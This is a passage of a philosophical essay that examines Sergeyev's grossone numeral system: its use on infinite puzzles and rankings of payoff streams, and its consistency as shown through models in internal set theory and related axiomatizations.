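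The example comes from the philosopher Jon Pérez Laraudogoitia. Identical particles lie at rest on a line, at distances of 1/2 metre, 1/4 metre, 1/8 metre and so on from a point 0. Someone sets the particle at 1/2 metre moving towards 0 at one metre per second. It hits the next particle and stops, and that particle moves on at the same speed until it hits the one after it. Within half a second every particle has passed on its motion and stopped. The energy of the moving particle has disappeared, although no collision loses any.

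Rizza puts ① particles on the line. The last one, 1/2^① metres from 0, has no other particle to hit, so it keeps moving towards 0 at one metre per second, and no energy is lost. He concludes that the apparent loss comes from using numerals that describe only the beginning of the process.

This solution changes the problem. The usual analysis uses only the condition that after each particle there is another one for it to hit, and does not require anyone to name the particles. A line with a last particle does not meet this condition, and nobody disputes that its last particle keeps moving, since the same happens with ten particles.

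Rizza considers the objection that someone might allow only as many particles as there are numbers expressible in decimal numerals. He answers that grossone numerals cannot give the size of such a collection, and that limits on what we can express do not break physical laws. But if we can't describe a line without a last particle in the system, we can't use it to show what would happen on one.

### Leaving Hell

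We can apply the same technique to the six decision puzzles that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne collected. In one of them, God offers a man in Purgatory a deal. If he spends a day in Hell, he earns two days in Heaven, after which he returns to Purgatory forever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. God repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell, adding the new days in Heaven to those the man has already earned. The man accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

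Let a day in Heaven count as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. If a man leaves Hell after n days and then spends 2n days in Heaven, his total is 2n − n = n, so leaving later is always better. But if he never leaves, he gets −1 every day. Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this kind of drop "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*.

If eternity has ① days, the man can use all his days in Heaven only if 3n is at most ①. Up to n = ①/3, his total is n. If he stays longer, he has only ① − n days left for Heaven, and his total is ① − 2n. The best plan is to leave after ①/3 days, for a total of ①/3. If he never leaves, his total is −①. The total does not drop suddenly, because each day he stays after day ①/3 lowers it by 2.

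The solution is exact, but the man cannot use it, because the calculation favors staying on every finite day, and he will still be in Hell after any finite number of days. The usual analysis also favors staying on any single day. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that binding commitments can save rational people from such losses. A man who could commit in advance to leaving after a million days would do far better than one who decided each evening.

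### Satan's bets

Grossone works better on their puzzle about planets. God has picked one of infinitely many planets at random, and Satan offers Gabriel one bet on each. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picked planet n and otherwise receives 1/2ⁿ dollars. The chance of losing any one bet is infinitesimal, so Gabriel accepts them all. He loses $2 on the planet God picked and wins less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + ... = $1 on all the others.

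With ① planets, the expected value of bet n is

(1 − 1/①)/2ⁿ − 2/①

The expected value of the nth bet is positive for every finite n. But the possible gain halves with each bet, while the expected loss stays close to 2/①. The bets become unfavourable once n passes about log₂ ① − 1, so Gabriel should accept only the earlier ones. He then wins almost $1, with an infinitesimal chance of losing one of his bets.

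The grossone solution removes the puzzle while keeping the ordinary rule that a person should accept favourable bets. It needs planets with infinite numbers, because only the bets on those can be unfavourable. If every planet has a finite number, each bet is favourable and the loss is still certain. Arntzenius and colleagues instead keep all the bets favourable. Philosophers often treat accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as a sign of irrational beliefs, but Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Dutch book arguments fail when there are infinitely many bets.

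### Burning roubles

In another of their puzzles, a bank makes a man infinitely many offers within an hour. Each time it gives him the ten roubles with the lowest serial numbers it has left, and he must then burn the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. He gains nine roubles each time. But he burns rouble 1 after the first offer, rouble 2 after the second, and so on, which leaves him with none at the end of the hour.

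Over ① offers he receives 10① roubles, burns those numbered 1 to ①, and keeps the 9① numbered from ① + 1 to 10①. If the bank's serial numbers stop at ①, it can make only ①/10 offers, and he ends up with 0.9① roubles, which is also an infinite amount.

In the usual analysis, the result depends on which roubles he burns. If he burned numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on, he would keep all the others, although he would still gain nine roubles each time. It seems strange that the choice between identical banknotes decides whether he ends up with nothing. The grossone total doesn't depend on this choice. But if every rouble has a finite number, the usual result follows directly from the story, since we can say exactly when he burned each one.

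### Bertrand's paradox

In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners on it. He gave three methods of choosing the chord, with different answers:

- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than the side when the second point falls between the other two corners. The chance is 1/3.
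- Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it. The chord is longer than the side when the point is less than half a radius from the centre. The chance is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord. The chord is longer when the point lies within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

In 2018 Rizza used grossone to argue for the method with two points on the circle, because only this method spreads the chords evenly around the circle. One reviewer thought it unwise to draw philosophical conclusions from such a controversial system before mathematicians had accepted it as a tool. Philosophers also attacked the calculus of Newton and Leibniz for its paradoxes, but its success in applications made their complaints irrelevant, and the reviewer saw no comparable success for grossone.

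This criticism concerns the reputation of grossone more than Rizza's argument. A calculation shows a more direct problem. Put ① equally spaced points on the circle and start from one of them. Of the other ① − 1 points, ①/3 − 1 give a chord longer than the side, so the chance is

(①/3 − 1)/(① − 1)

With 12 points the same formula gives 3/11, and with ① points it gives a number infinitesimally less than 1/3. If we instead put ① equally spaced points on a radius, the chance is infinitesimally close to 1/2. Using grossone makes each of Bertrand's answers more precise, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

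The choice depends on what counts as spreading the chords evenly. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for 1/2 in 1973, because only the radius method gives the same distribution of chords when we move the circle slightly. Neither his argument nor the appeal to even spacing around the circle requires infinite numbers.

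## Whether the definition of grossone is consistent

The totals and expected values calculated so far treat ① as a whole number that obeys the usual arithmetic. If Sergeyev's definition contradicted itself, these results would be worthless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. We could then prove both that (2, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...) and that it is worse.

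### The last-number objection

The most direct objection has three premises:

1. ① is the last natural number.
2. Adding 1 to a natural number gives a natural number.
3. The result is larger than the number we started with.

If ① is the last natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number always gives another natural number, then ① + 1 is a natural number larger than the last one, which is impossible. Sergeyev avoids the contradiction by rejecting the second premise, since he places ① + 1 outside ℕ. But that premise is one of Peano's axioms, and nearly all mathematicians use "natural number" for something that obeys them.

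Another of Peano's axioms, mathematical induction, is harder to reconcile with grossone. If 1 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. The number 1 is finite, and adding 1 to a finite number gives a finite number. By induction every natural number is finite, yet Sergeyev's ℕ contains the infinite number ①. Rejecting premise 2 doesn't help, because the argument uses only elements of ℕ.

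Nugraha, McKubre-Jordens and Diener (2020), in *Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis*, give the same argument in another form. Every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member, so if some natural numbers are infinite, there is a least infinite one, s. But s − 1 is also infinite, and it is smaller. To avoid this contradiction, Sergeyev has to say that induction does not apply to the property of being finite, but the Infinite Unit Axiom does not specify which properties induction applies to.

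Gutman and colleagues also call the definition circular, because ① is the number of elements of a set that contains ①. This is less serious than a contradiction. For every whole number x, the set {1, 2, ..., x} has x elements, so describing ① as both the size and the last member of ℕ does not distinguish it from any other number. The three properties in the axiom therefore have to define ① on their own.

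### One set or two

Sergeyev's critics object that ℕ "in the popular sense" has no greatest element. In *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis*, he replies that he and they observe the same set with different tools, and he asks whether popularity is a reason to refuse a mathematical definition.

The definition of grossone is not consistent. Anyone may define a set with a last member and call it ℕ, but this definition treats that set as the usual set of natural numbers. A stronger lens can show that what looked like two dots is really ten, but "no natural number is the last" is not a blurred version of "① is the last natural number". The two statements contradict each other, so they cannot both be true of one set, however accurately we describe it.

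Margenstern (2011), in *Using Grossone to count the number of elements of infinite sets*, defends Sergeyev by arguing that Peano's axiom "works on another plan", because it ignores the practical limits on expressing numbers. The axiom does ignore those limits, but they do not make ① the last number, since anyone who can write ① can also write ① + 1.

Louis Kauffman's *Infinite Computations and the Generic Finite* (2014) uses two symbols instead. One stands for the usual natural numbers {1, 2, 3, ...}, in which every n has a successor n + 1. The other stands for {1, 2, ..., ① − 1, ①}, which Kauffman treats like the set of whole numbers up to some very large N. With separate symbols for the two sets, the last-number objection disappears. A proof is still needed that a set of the second kind can exist with a last member that satisfies the Infinite Unit Axiom.

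### Internal set theory

Gutman and Kutateladze found such a set in 2008, using internal set theory (IST), which Edward Nelson published in 1977. Nelson started from ZFC, the usual axioms for sets on which mathematicians base almost all of their subject. He added one new word, "standard", and three principles for using it:

- Idealization implies that some natural number is larger than every standard one.
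- Standardization lets us pick out standard members of a standard set by any condition, even one that uses the new word. Some standard set then has exactly those standard members.
- Transfer means that if an ordinary statement, one without the new word, is true of every standard object, it is true of every object. The statement may mention particular objects only if they are standard.

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and any others that we can define in ordinary mathematics are standard, and if n is standard, so is n + 1. "Standard" therefore corresponds to "finite" in Sergeyev's axiom. A natural number ν larger than every standard one is infinitely large. As Gutman and colleagues explain, Robinson extended the real numbers to include infinite ones, whereas Nelson identified them among the existing real numbers. So ν obeys Peano's axioms like any other natural number, and ν + 1 comes after it.

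The argument from induction now fails because induction applies to sets, and ZFC's rules for forming sets do not cover conditions that use the word "standard". In IST the standard natural numbers therefore do not form a set. Neither do the infinitely large ones, so they need not have a least member.

The set {1, 2, ..., ν} exists and has a last member. It is finite in the ordinary sense, because it has ν members and ν is a natural number. It is infinite only in the sense that its number of members is larger than any standard number.

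### The factorial model

Gutman and Kutateladze choose an infinitely large ν and let ① be its factorial:

① = ν! = 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × ν

They replace Sergeyev's ℕ with the set {1, 2, ..., ①} and check the three parts of the Infinite Unit Axiom.

Infinity holds because every standard n is smaller than ν, and ν is no larger than ν!.

Identity holds because its rules, such as ①/① = 1, are true of every positive whole number, and ν! is one.

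Every standard n is one of the factors 1, 2, ..., ν, so n divides ① = ν!. The numbers from 1 to ① therefore split into ①/n blocks of n consecutive numbers, and the set {k, k + n, k + 2n, ...} contains exactly one number from each block. For example, if n is 3 and k is 2, the set {2, 5, 8, ..., ① − 1} has one member in {1, 2, 3}, one in {4, 5, 6} and so on, so it has ①/3 members.

Postulate 3 also holds, because removing a member from {1, 2, ..., ①} leaves ① − 1 members by ordinary counting. Sergeyev's theorem that adding two natural numbers can lead outside ℕ is then unsurprising, since ① + 1 is not one of the numbers from 1 to ①.

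The factorial is only a convenient choice. The check of Divisibility uses only the fact that every standard number divides ν!, so 2 × ν!, (ν!)² and (ν + 1)! would also work. Some infinite numbers would not, such as ν! + 1, which is odd and so cannot be split into two equal classes.

The axiom leaves some questions about ① open, such as whether it is a perfect square. Both ν! and (ν!)² satisfy the axiom. The second is a square, but the first is not, because no factorial larger than 1 is a square, and this ordinary theorem about natural numbers applies to ν! too.

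### Keeping only finite numbers

Gutman and Kutateladze also describe a version in which every natural number is finite and there is no last natural number. In this version, ① = ν! is used only to measure the size of sets. To measure a set of finite numbers, we extend it by Standardization to a standard set, which may have infinitely large members, and count its members up to ①.

The set of finite odd numbers extends to the set of all odd numbers, including infinite ones. Of these, ①/2 are at most ①, so the set of finite odd numbers has size ①/2. The set of all finite numbers has size ①, and removing the number 1 reduces the size to ① − 1. A part is still always smaller than the whole, because any finite number missing from the part is below ① and so lowers the part's count.

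This version keeps Peano's axioms for finite numbers and all the sizes that Sergeyev calculates from Divisibility. But sets that match one to one can differ in size, as in Benci's theory of numerosities, and there is no last natural number. An endless payoff stream would have no period ①, although we could still use ① to measure its number of periods. Gutman and Kutateladze consider the version with {1, 2, ..., ①} much closer to Sergeyev's text.

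### What the model proves

The model shows that the axioms are consistent if the theory we built the model in is consistent. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and has a checkable list of axioms, so mathematicians usually settle for relative results like this one.

IST is a conservative extension of ZFC, which means that any statement without the word "standard" that can be proved in IST can also be proved in ZFC. The statement 0 = 1 doesn't contain that word, so if it could be proved in IST, it could also be proved in ZFC. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC is consistent if its axioms without the axiom of choice are. Gutman and colleagues combine these results to show that a contradiction derived from the Infinite Unit Axiom would lead to a contradiction in ordinary set theory. They apply this to a cleaned-up version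 of Sergeyev's theory that includes assumptions he uses but doesn't state.

A simpler argument leads to nearly the same conclusion. Infinity can be treated as an endless list of statements, 1 < ①, 2 < ①, 3 < ① and so on, and Divisibility can be treated the same way. Every proof has finitely many steps, so a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these statements. Suppose it uses those for n up to 10. They all become true if we replace ① with 10! = 3,628,800 and ℕ with the numbers from 1 to 3,628,800. The proof would then derive a contradiction from facts about an ordinary finite number. The general principle is compactness, which says that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one (Ternullo 2022, *Alternative Conceptions of the Infinite*).

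Unlike the argument with 10!, IST has a word for "finite" that can be used inside a proof. But neither argument justifies every use that Sergeyev makes of his postulates. He applies Postulate 3 to all sets and processes and also relies on exact one-to-one matching. These two rules conflict when applied to the collection of all finite numbers, because adding 1 to each number matches the whole collection with a part of it, as in the Gross Hotel. In IST that collection is not a set, so the rules don't apply to it.

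In this model, Sergeyev's claim that {1, 2, ..., ①} is the whole of ℕ fails, because the ordinary natural numbers continue beyond ν! and the set is a finite part of them. A payoff stream over ① periods is then a finite stream that lasts longer than any standard number of periods.

### Sergeyev's objections to the model

In *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis*, Sergeyev calls the model a straw man, saying that his critics introduce a different object, admit that it is not the number of elements of ℕ, call it grossone and attack it. He concludes that ν! cannot be ①, because ① is the size of ℕ and ν! is not.

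Whether this is right depends on what ℕ stands for. The number ν! is the size of {1, 2, ..., ν!}, and Sergeyev writes ℕ as the numbers from 1 to ①. To prove consistency, it is enough to find a set and a number that together satisfy the axiom. Sergeyev could answer by naming a property of his ℕ that {1, 2, ..., ν!} lacks, but under Postulate 2 he declines to say what the objects of his theory are. His charge would be fair if the critics had claimed that ① really is a factorial, since the model also works with (ν!)², which is not a factorial.

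Sergeyev also objects that his critics do not model Postulates 1 and 2. Those postulates are about what people can carry out and what they should try to explain, so no choice of numbers could satisfy or violate them. He compares his critics' attempt to model his theory to reducing constructivism, which accepts only objects that we can construct, to traditional mathematics. But logicians build models of constructive theories inside traditional mathematics, and these models show that the theories are consistent without committing constructivists to traditional mathematics.

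Sergeyev's other main objection is to the phrase "Fix an arbitrary infinitely large natural ν". He takes fixing a variable to mean giving it a value, as in n = 34 or n = ① − 1. Non-standard analysis has no numerals for particular infinite numbers, so he asks how anyone could fix ν.

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so we can fix a prime with more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits and reason about it, although nobody could write it out. The reasoning is sound as long as it relies only on what we assumed about the number. Reasoning about ① is sound under the same condition. The axiom is true of ν!, 2 × ν! and many other numbers, so the symbol ① does not pick out one of them.

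Sergeyev adds that non-standard analysis can describe only properties that all infinite numbers share. This is wrong, since ν! is even and ν! + 1 is odd. He is right that if someone introduces two infinite numbers separately, we can't tell which is larger. Grossone avoids this problem by having only one basic infinite unit, as does Gutman and Kutateladze's model.

### Lolli's axioms

The logician Gabriele Lolli is more sympathetic. His *Metamathematical investigations on the theory of Grossone* (2015) proposes formal axioms intended to respect Sergeyev's principles. He starts from Peano's axioms, in a language that can also describe sets of numbers, and adds the symbol ①. His logic is predicative, which roughly means that a condition defining a set may refer to all numbers but not to all sets of numbers.

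Lolli finds that Divisibility can be simplified to the assumption that ①/n is a number for every finite n, without assuming the sizes of infinitely many sets. The sizes come from a measure μ with two axioms: a set with one member has measure 1, and the measures of disjoint sets add up. Calude and Dumitrescu use the same axioms for their lottery. The even numbers up to ① are 2 × 1, 2 × 2, ..., 2 × ①/2, so their measure is ①/2. Sergeyev's postulate about the sizes of sets therefore becomes a theorem.

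Lolli's theory is a conservative extension of Peano arithmetic, so ① adds no new theorems about ordinary numbers. The theory is therefore consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Nugraha and colleagues quote Lolli's remark that the theorem is "of course conditional" on this. The condition is easier to accept than the consistency of set theory, because set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

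Lolli keeps ①, Divisibility and the rule that the part is less than the whole, and he needs no ultrafilter. But his theory contains Peano arithmetic, in which every number has a successor, so ① + 1 is also a number. Sergeyev's ℕ corresponds to the numbers up to ①, as it does in the factorial model. Ternullo lists as open questions whether the measure extends to more complex sets, such as sets of fractions or real numbers, and what set theory would be like with grossone added.

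Nugraha and colleagues offer a simpler proof of consistency, because they find Lolli's technically demanding. Each of their numbers is a list of coefficients for the whole-number powers of an infinite unit. They compare two lists from the highest power down, and the first coefficient that differs decides which number is larger. ① has the coefficient 1 for the first power and 0 for the others. They check Infinity and Identity, define ①/n as the list with 1/n in place of 1, and conclude that grossone theory in general is consistent. That conclusion is too strong, because Divisibility also gives the sizes of sets, and they do not measure any sets. Nothing in their system makes ①/2 a whole number, and the system does not contain √①, which would need the power ½.

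### A theory with a real last number

Montagna, Simi and Sorbi accept premise 1 of the last-number objection literally. In *Taking the Pirahã seriously* (2015), they construct theories in which ① is the greatest number and anything that would be larger is treated as equal to ①, so ① + 1 = ①.

Treating ① as the last number looks like a return to ∞, because over ① periods the streams (2, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) would both total ①, which violates Strong Pareto. Montagna and colleagues avoid the problem by never calculating close to ①. They require a sequence of smaller infinite numbers, each exponentially larger than the one before, and use one of these wherever Sergeyev uses ①, which leaves room above it for sums and products. With such a number as the horizon, the two streams have different totals again, but the horizon is no longer the last number.

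Nelson's predicative arithmetic, which is much weaker than Peano's, is enough to establish that their theories are consistent. In these theories, every set is larger than each of its proper parts, two sets have the same size exactly when they can be matched one to one, and every series has a sum that doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The last result applies only to series and rearrangements that the theories can express, so it doesn't cover a rearrangement of "the finite periods" alone.

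Montagna and colleagues also say they did not follow Sergeyev more closely because, once he allows numbers beyond ①, the difference between his extended natural numbers and those of non-standard analysis becomes "very tenuous". We could just as well work with the non-standard natural numbers and call one of the infinite ones grossone.

### The sine of ①

Even a consistent axiom may be too weak to justify the calculations people make with it. When one of the four critics asked Sergeyev by email for the sine of grossone, he answered that it is sin(grossone). The identity sin² x + cos² x = 1 holds for every real number x, and Gutman and colleagues ask how the Infinity Computer could determine that it also holds for ① unless somebody had supplied every such identity separately.

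For the hyperreal numbers, the transfer principle gives sin²(ω) + cos²(ω) = 1. The infinite number ω comes from the sequence (1, 2, 3, ...), so its sine comes from (sin 1, sin 2, sin 3, ...) and its cosine from (cos 1, cos 2, cos 3, ...). Squaring and adding these sequences gives 1 in every position, so the sum is 1.

The same construction does not give sin ω a definite value. The sequence of sines is positive in some positions and negative in others, so whether sin ω is positive depends on the ultrafilter. A specialist in hyperreal numbers who was asked for the sine of ω could say little more than "sin ω, which lies between −1 and 1". Sergeyev's answer to the question he was asked is no worse. The critics' better objection is that he has no general reason to believe that sin(①) lies between −1 and 1, or that it obeys any other law that sines obey.

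In his 2018 paper, Sergeyev writes that we can evaluate functions at infinite numbers in the same way as at finite ones. This is clear for x² + 3x, because we only need to multiply and add, but sine has no such finite formula. In the factorial model, ν! is an ordinary real number, so it has a sine, and the ordinary identity applies to it without any further principle.

### Which properties carry over

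Sergeyev cannot add a rule that whatever is true of every finite number is true of ①, because that rule is false. Every finite number is finite, and ① is not. Also, n + 1 belongs to Sergeyev's ℕ for every finite n, but ① + 1 does not. He needs a rule that allows some properties and excludes others.

The transfer principle is such a rule, because it is limited to first-order statements. Montagna and colleagues read the Infinite Unit Axiom as a principle of this kind and show what follows if we apply it to every property it covers. Let S be any true statement of ordinary arithmetic. Every finite number x then has the property "x = x, and S is true". The rule would give ① this property too, so S would also be true of the extended natural numbers. Exactly the same arithmetical statements would therefore be true of the extended natural numbers and the finite numbers. By Gödel's results, no list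 of axioms that a computer could generate settles all of those statements, so nobody could write down a complete set of axioms for such a theory.

Nelson's Transfer requires less because it is conditional. It lets us extend a statement from all standard objects to all objects only after we have established it for the standard ones, so we don't need to know in advance which statements are true.

### Adding up to ①

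The sum 1 + 2 + ... + ① already depends on extending rules for finite sums to an infinite one. The usual definition of the sum, S(n), starts with S(1) = 1 and continues with S(n + 1) = S(n) + n + 1. This fixes S(n) for every finite n, but repeating it never brings us to S(①). Pairing the payoffs to get ①(① + 1)/2 moves infinitely many terms, whereas the law a + b = b + a swaps two at a time. It also replaces ①/2 copies of ① + 1 with a product, although we could never finish adding that many copies.

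Induction proves that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every finite n. The formula gives 1 for n = 1, and if it holds for n, the next sum is n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, as the formula requires. But this proves the formula only for numbers that we can reach from 1 in finitely many steps, and ① is not one of them. The three parts of the Infinite Unit Axiom do not justify extending the formula to ①, since none of them mentions sums or induction.

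A reviewer in zbMATH, a database of reviews of mathematical publications, thinks we can read ① as a generic large natural number. On that reading, we can replace n with ① because the formula holds for every large n, but ① is a variable and not a particular infinite number.

The formal versions differ in whether they justify using the formula for a sum of ① terms. In the factorial model, induction proves the formula for every natural number, and ν! is a natural number, so the total is 0.5①² + 0.5①. Lolli's theory gives the same result, because Peano's induction applies to ①. In the theories of Montagna and colleagues, the formula works for the smaller infinite numbers but not for ①, because the total would exceed the largest number. In the system of Nugraha and colleagues, we can calculate 0.5①² + 0.5①, but the sum of ① terms that it should equal is not defined.

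A payoff stream that follows an arithmetical rule therefore has a total over ① periods in both the factorial model and Lolli's theory, even if no neat formula for the total exists. But the total can depend on which number we choose as ①. Suppose a stream pays 1 in every period whose number begins with the digit 1, and nothing in the others. If one suitable choice of ① begins with 250, the stream pays out in about 44 per cent of the periods. Twice that number also satisfies the axiom, but it begins with 50, and the stream then pays out in only about 22 per cent. The stream is therefore better than one that pays 0.3 in every period under the first choice of ①, but worse under the second.

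## How grossone rankings compare with overtaking and hyperreal sums

Two other methods rank payoff streams without discounting. The overtaking criterion compares partial sums and uses no infinite numbers. Hyperreal sums give each stream an infinite total, much as grossone does, but without the Infinite Unit Axiom.

### Hyperreal sums

A sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal number, and Ord defines the total of a payoff stream as the hyperreal number that its partial sums represent. The partial sums of (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3, ..., which represent ω. Those of (2, 2, 2, ...) represent 2ω, and those of (0, 1, 1, ...) represent ω − 1. The first n terms of (1, 2, 3, ...) add up to n(n + 1)/2, so its total is ω(ω + 1)/2.

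The hyperreal totals are the grossone totals with ω in place of ①. In Ord's method, a formula that holds for every finite number of periods also holds for ω, because the calculation is the same in every position. Grossone totals also require extending the formula from finite numbers to ①, but the Infinite Unit Axiom does not justify this step.

Ranking payoff streams by their hyperreal sums satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Raising one payoff by 1 raises every partial sum from that period on by 1, so the total also rises by 1. Swapping the payoffs of finitely many periods changes only finitely many partial sums, so the sequence of partial sums still represents the same hyperreal number.

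Economists used hyperreal numbers to study endless futures before Ord's paper. Cai and Nitta studied how much a country should save. A plan that ends in period T should leave no capital for period T + 1, but for an endless plan this condition would refer to period ∞ + 1, which has no meaning. They therefore gave the plan an infinite hyperreal end date, solved for it as they would for a finite plan, and rounded off the infinitesimals. Under two conditions, the result is also the best plan by the overtaking criterion.

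Pivato's *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008) gives every payoff stream a hyperreal value, even if its payoffs grow exponentially. His ranking avoids two faults that the economist Graciela Chichilnisky named. In a "dictatorship of the present", payoffs after some date cannot affect a comparison, as happens with discounting when payoffs are bounded. In a "dictatorship of the future", changing finitely many payoffs never affects a comparison, as with the long-run average. A survey by Pivato and Fleurbaey lists hyperreal criteria beside overtaking, averaging and criteria that focus on the worst-off.

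### Why the rankings match overtaking

The running total of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is 1 higher than that of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) after every odd period and equal to it after every even one. If the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, the first stream is better by 1, and otherwise the two streams tie. Ord considers one stream definitely better only if it is better for every ultrafilter. He points out that this gives exactly the same ranking as the overtaking criterion.

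If stream x overtakes stream y, its partial sums are larger at all but finitely many positions. Every nonprincipal ultrafilter contains the set of these positions, so x has the larger hyperreal sum whichever one is used.

Suppose that x does not overtake y. Then the partial sum of x is no larger than that of y at infinitely many positions. Any infinite set of positions belongs to some ultrafilter. Under an ultrafilter that contains the set of these positions, the total of x is no larger than the total of y, so x is not definitely better.

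Kauffman's version of grossone leads to the same ranking. In *Infinite Computations and the Generic Finite*, he drops Divisibility and treats ① as a generic number. A statement about ① is true if it holds for all finite numbers past some point. For the statement that one total is larger than another, this is the definition of overtaking. He leaves the sum of 1 − 1 + 1 − ... as a formula containing (−1)^①, whose value depends on whether an even or an odd number replaces ①.

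### What Divisibility adds

Sergeyev's ① is, by axiom, a multiple of every finite number, and this axiom can settle a comparison in which the stream with the larger partial sum keeps changing. One stream is better than another for every number that could serve as ① if and only if, for some finite number M, the first stream's partial sum is larger in every period that is a multiple of M.

If the first stream's partial sums are larger at every finite multiple of M, they are also larger at ①, because ① is a multiple of M. (This again assumes that what holds at every finite multiple also holds at ①.) If there is no such M, then each of the numbers 1!, 2!, 3!, ... has a multiple at which the first stream is not ahead. The sequence of these multiples represents an infinite hyperreal number. This number is divisible by every finite n, because every term from the nth on is a multiple of n, so it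 satisfies the axiom. If we use it as ①, the first stream is not better.

A stream that overtakes another always passes the divisibility test. For example, if its partial sums stay ahead after period 200, they are ahead at every multiple of 201. Divisibility therefore preserves every ranking given by the overtaking criterion and adds others. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) have equal partial sums at every multiple of 2, so both total ①/2. The stream (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) ranks below a stream of zeros because its total is −①/2.

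Hyperreal numbers can give the same verdicts. Cai and Nitta note that every infinite end date has its own version of the overtaking criterion. If the date comes from the sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., the criterion compares partial sums only at those periods. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... gives ω and the ordinary criterion. The factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, ... give ω!, which is a multiple of every finite positive integer. Summing hyperreal payoffs up to ω! instead of ω gives every verdict that Divisibility adds, so the extra verdicts come from the choice of the last period.

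### Insight or convention

Sergeyev (2012), in *On accuracy of mathematical languages*, treats traditional analysis and grossone as languages of different accuracy, like weaker and stronger lenses. On this view, the sequence (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) always had the total −①/2, but the older notation was too coarse to express it.

The best reason to believe that ① is even is that odd and even periods seem equally numerous. If ① were odd, there would be one more odd period than even periods, and nothing about an endless future seems to favour the odd ones. But this intuition supports only the claim that about half of the periods are odd, which holds whether we stop at 1,000 or at 1,001. The total of (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) depends on whether the number of periods is even or odd, since one extra period changes it from −①/2 to ①/2 + 1.

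Delaying the stream by one period also changes its total to ①/2. Someone who ranks streams this way should refuse the stream if it starts today, accept it if it starts tomorrow, and refuse it if it starts the day after.

Ord has a good defence of the effect of delays on growing streams. Delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) by one period gives (0, 1, 2, ...), which is the same as subtracting 1 from every payoff, so any method that satisfies Strong Pareto must rank the delayed stream lower. This defence does not extend to (1, −2, 3, −4, ...). Delaying that stream lowers the payoffs in odd periods and raises them in even periods, so Strong Pareto does not rank the two streams.

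The result also depends on how we number the periods. Sergeyev starts the natural numbers at 1, so if we call the first period 0 and use every natural number after that, there are ① + 1 periods, and the same payoffs total ①/2 + 1. He could insist that an endless future has ① periods whatever we call them, but then his decision, rather than the numbering, determines how many periods there are.

The tie between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) has a different drawback. Dubey and Laguzzi want rankings to satisfy stationarity, which means that if two streams have the same first payoff, removing it from both should not change which is better. This keeps a plan consistent over time, because a period with the same payoff in both options cannot reverse the choice between them.

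Suppose the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) tie, and put a 0 in front of each. By stationarity, the resulting streams (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) also tie. Since (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) ties with both (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), those two must tie with each other. But they differ only in the first period, where one has 1 and the other has 0, so they cannot tie under Strong Pareto. A ranking that satisfies both stationarity and Strong Pareto therefore cannot treat the original streams as equal.

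With grossone, the original streams both total ①/2. After the extra 0, the totals are ①/2 and ①/2 − 1, so adding the same payoff to both streams breaks the tie. A hyperreal sum with one fixed ultrafilter has the same fault. If the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, the first stream is better by 1 before we add the 0, and the streams tie afterwards. The overtaking criterion satisfies stationarity, because a shared first payoff only delays the differences between the partial sums by one period.

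Ord also considers averaging over ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them would count the odd positions and half the even ones. For (1, −2, 3, −4, ...), the average of −ω/2 and ω/2 + 1/2 is 1/4, which several older summation methods also give. The same average would put (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ahead of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) by 1/2, even if both sequences had an extra 0 in front. Ord leaves this as a suggestion because the average is hard to define properly, but the idea shows that a tie is not the only reasonable precise answer.

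I think the extra rankings are conventions. They are consistent, and Kauffman is right that both an even ① and a generic one can be useful. But nothing in the payoffs supports −①/2 over ①/2 + 1, and a ranking of policies should not depend on that choice.

### A stream that the axiom leaves open

Some streams stay undecided even with Divisibility. Suppose a stream pays 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, ... in the square-numbered periods 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, ..., and 0 in all other periods. Its running total is 1 after an odd number of squares and −1 after an even number.

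There are ⌊√①⌋ squares among the ① periods, so the total is 1 if ⌊√①⌋ is odd and −1 if it is even. Margenstern's *Using Grossone to count the number of elements of infinite sets* defines this number as the number of elements of the set of all x with x² ≤ ①. We cannot tell from this definition whether the number is odd.

The axiom allows both. Let L be the factorial of an infinitely large number, as in Gutman and Kutateladze's factorial model. L is a multiple of every finite number, so it is even.

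First let ① = L². L² is infinite and a multiple of every finite number, so it satisfies the axiom. Its square root, L, is even, and the stream totals −1.

Now let ① = L² + 3L. Both terms are multiples of every finite number, so this also satisfies the axiom. Since

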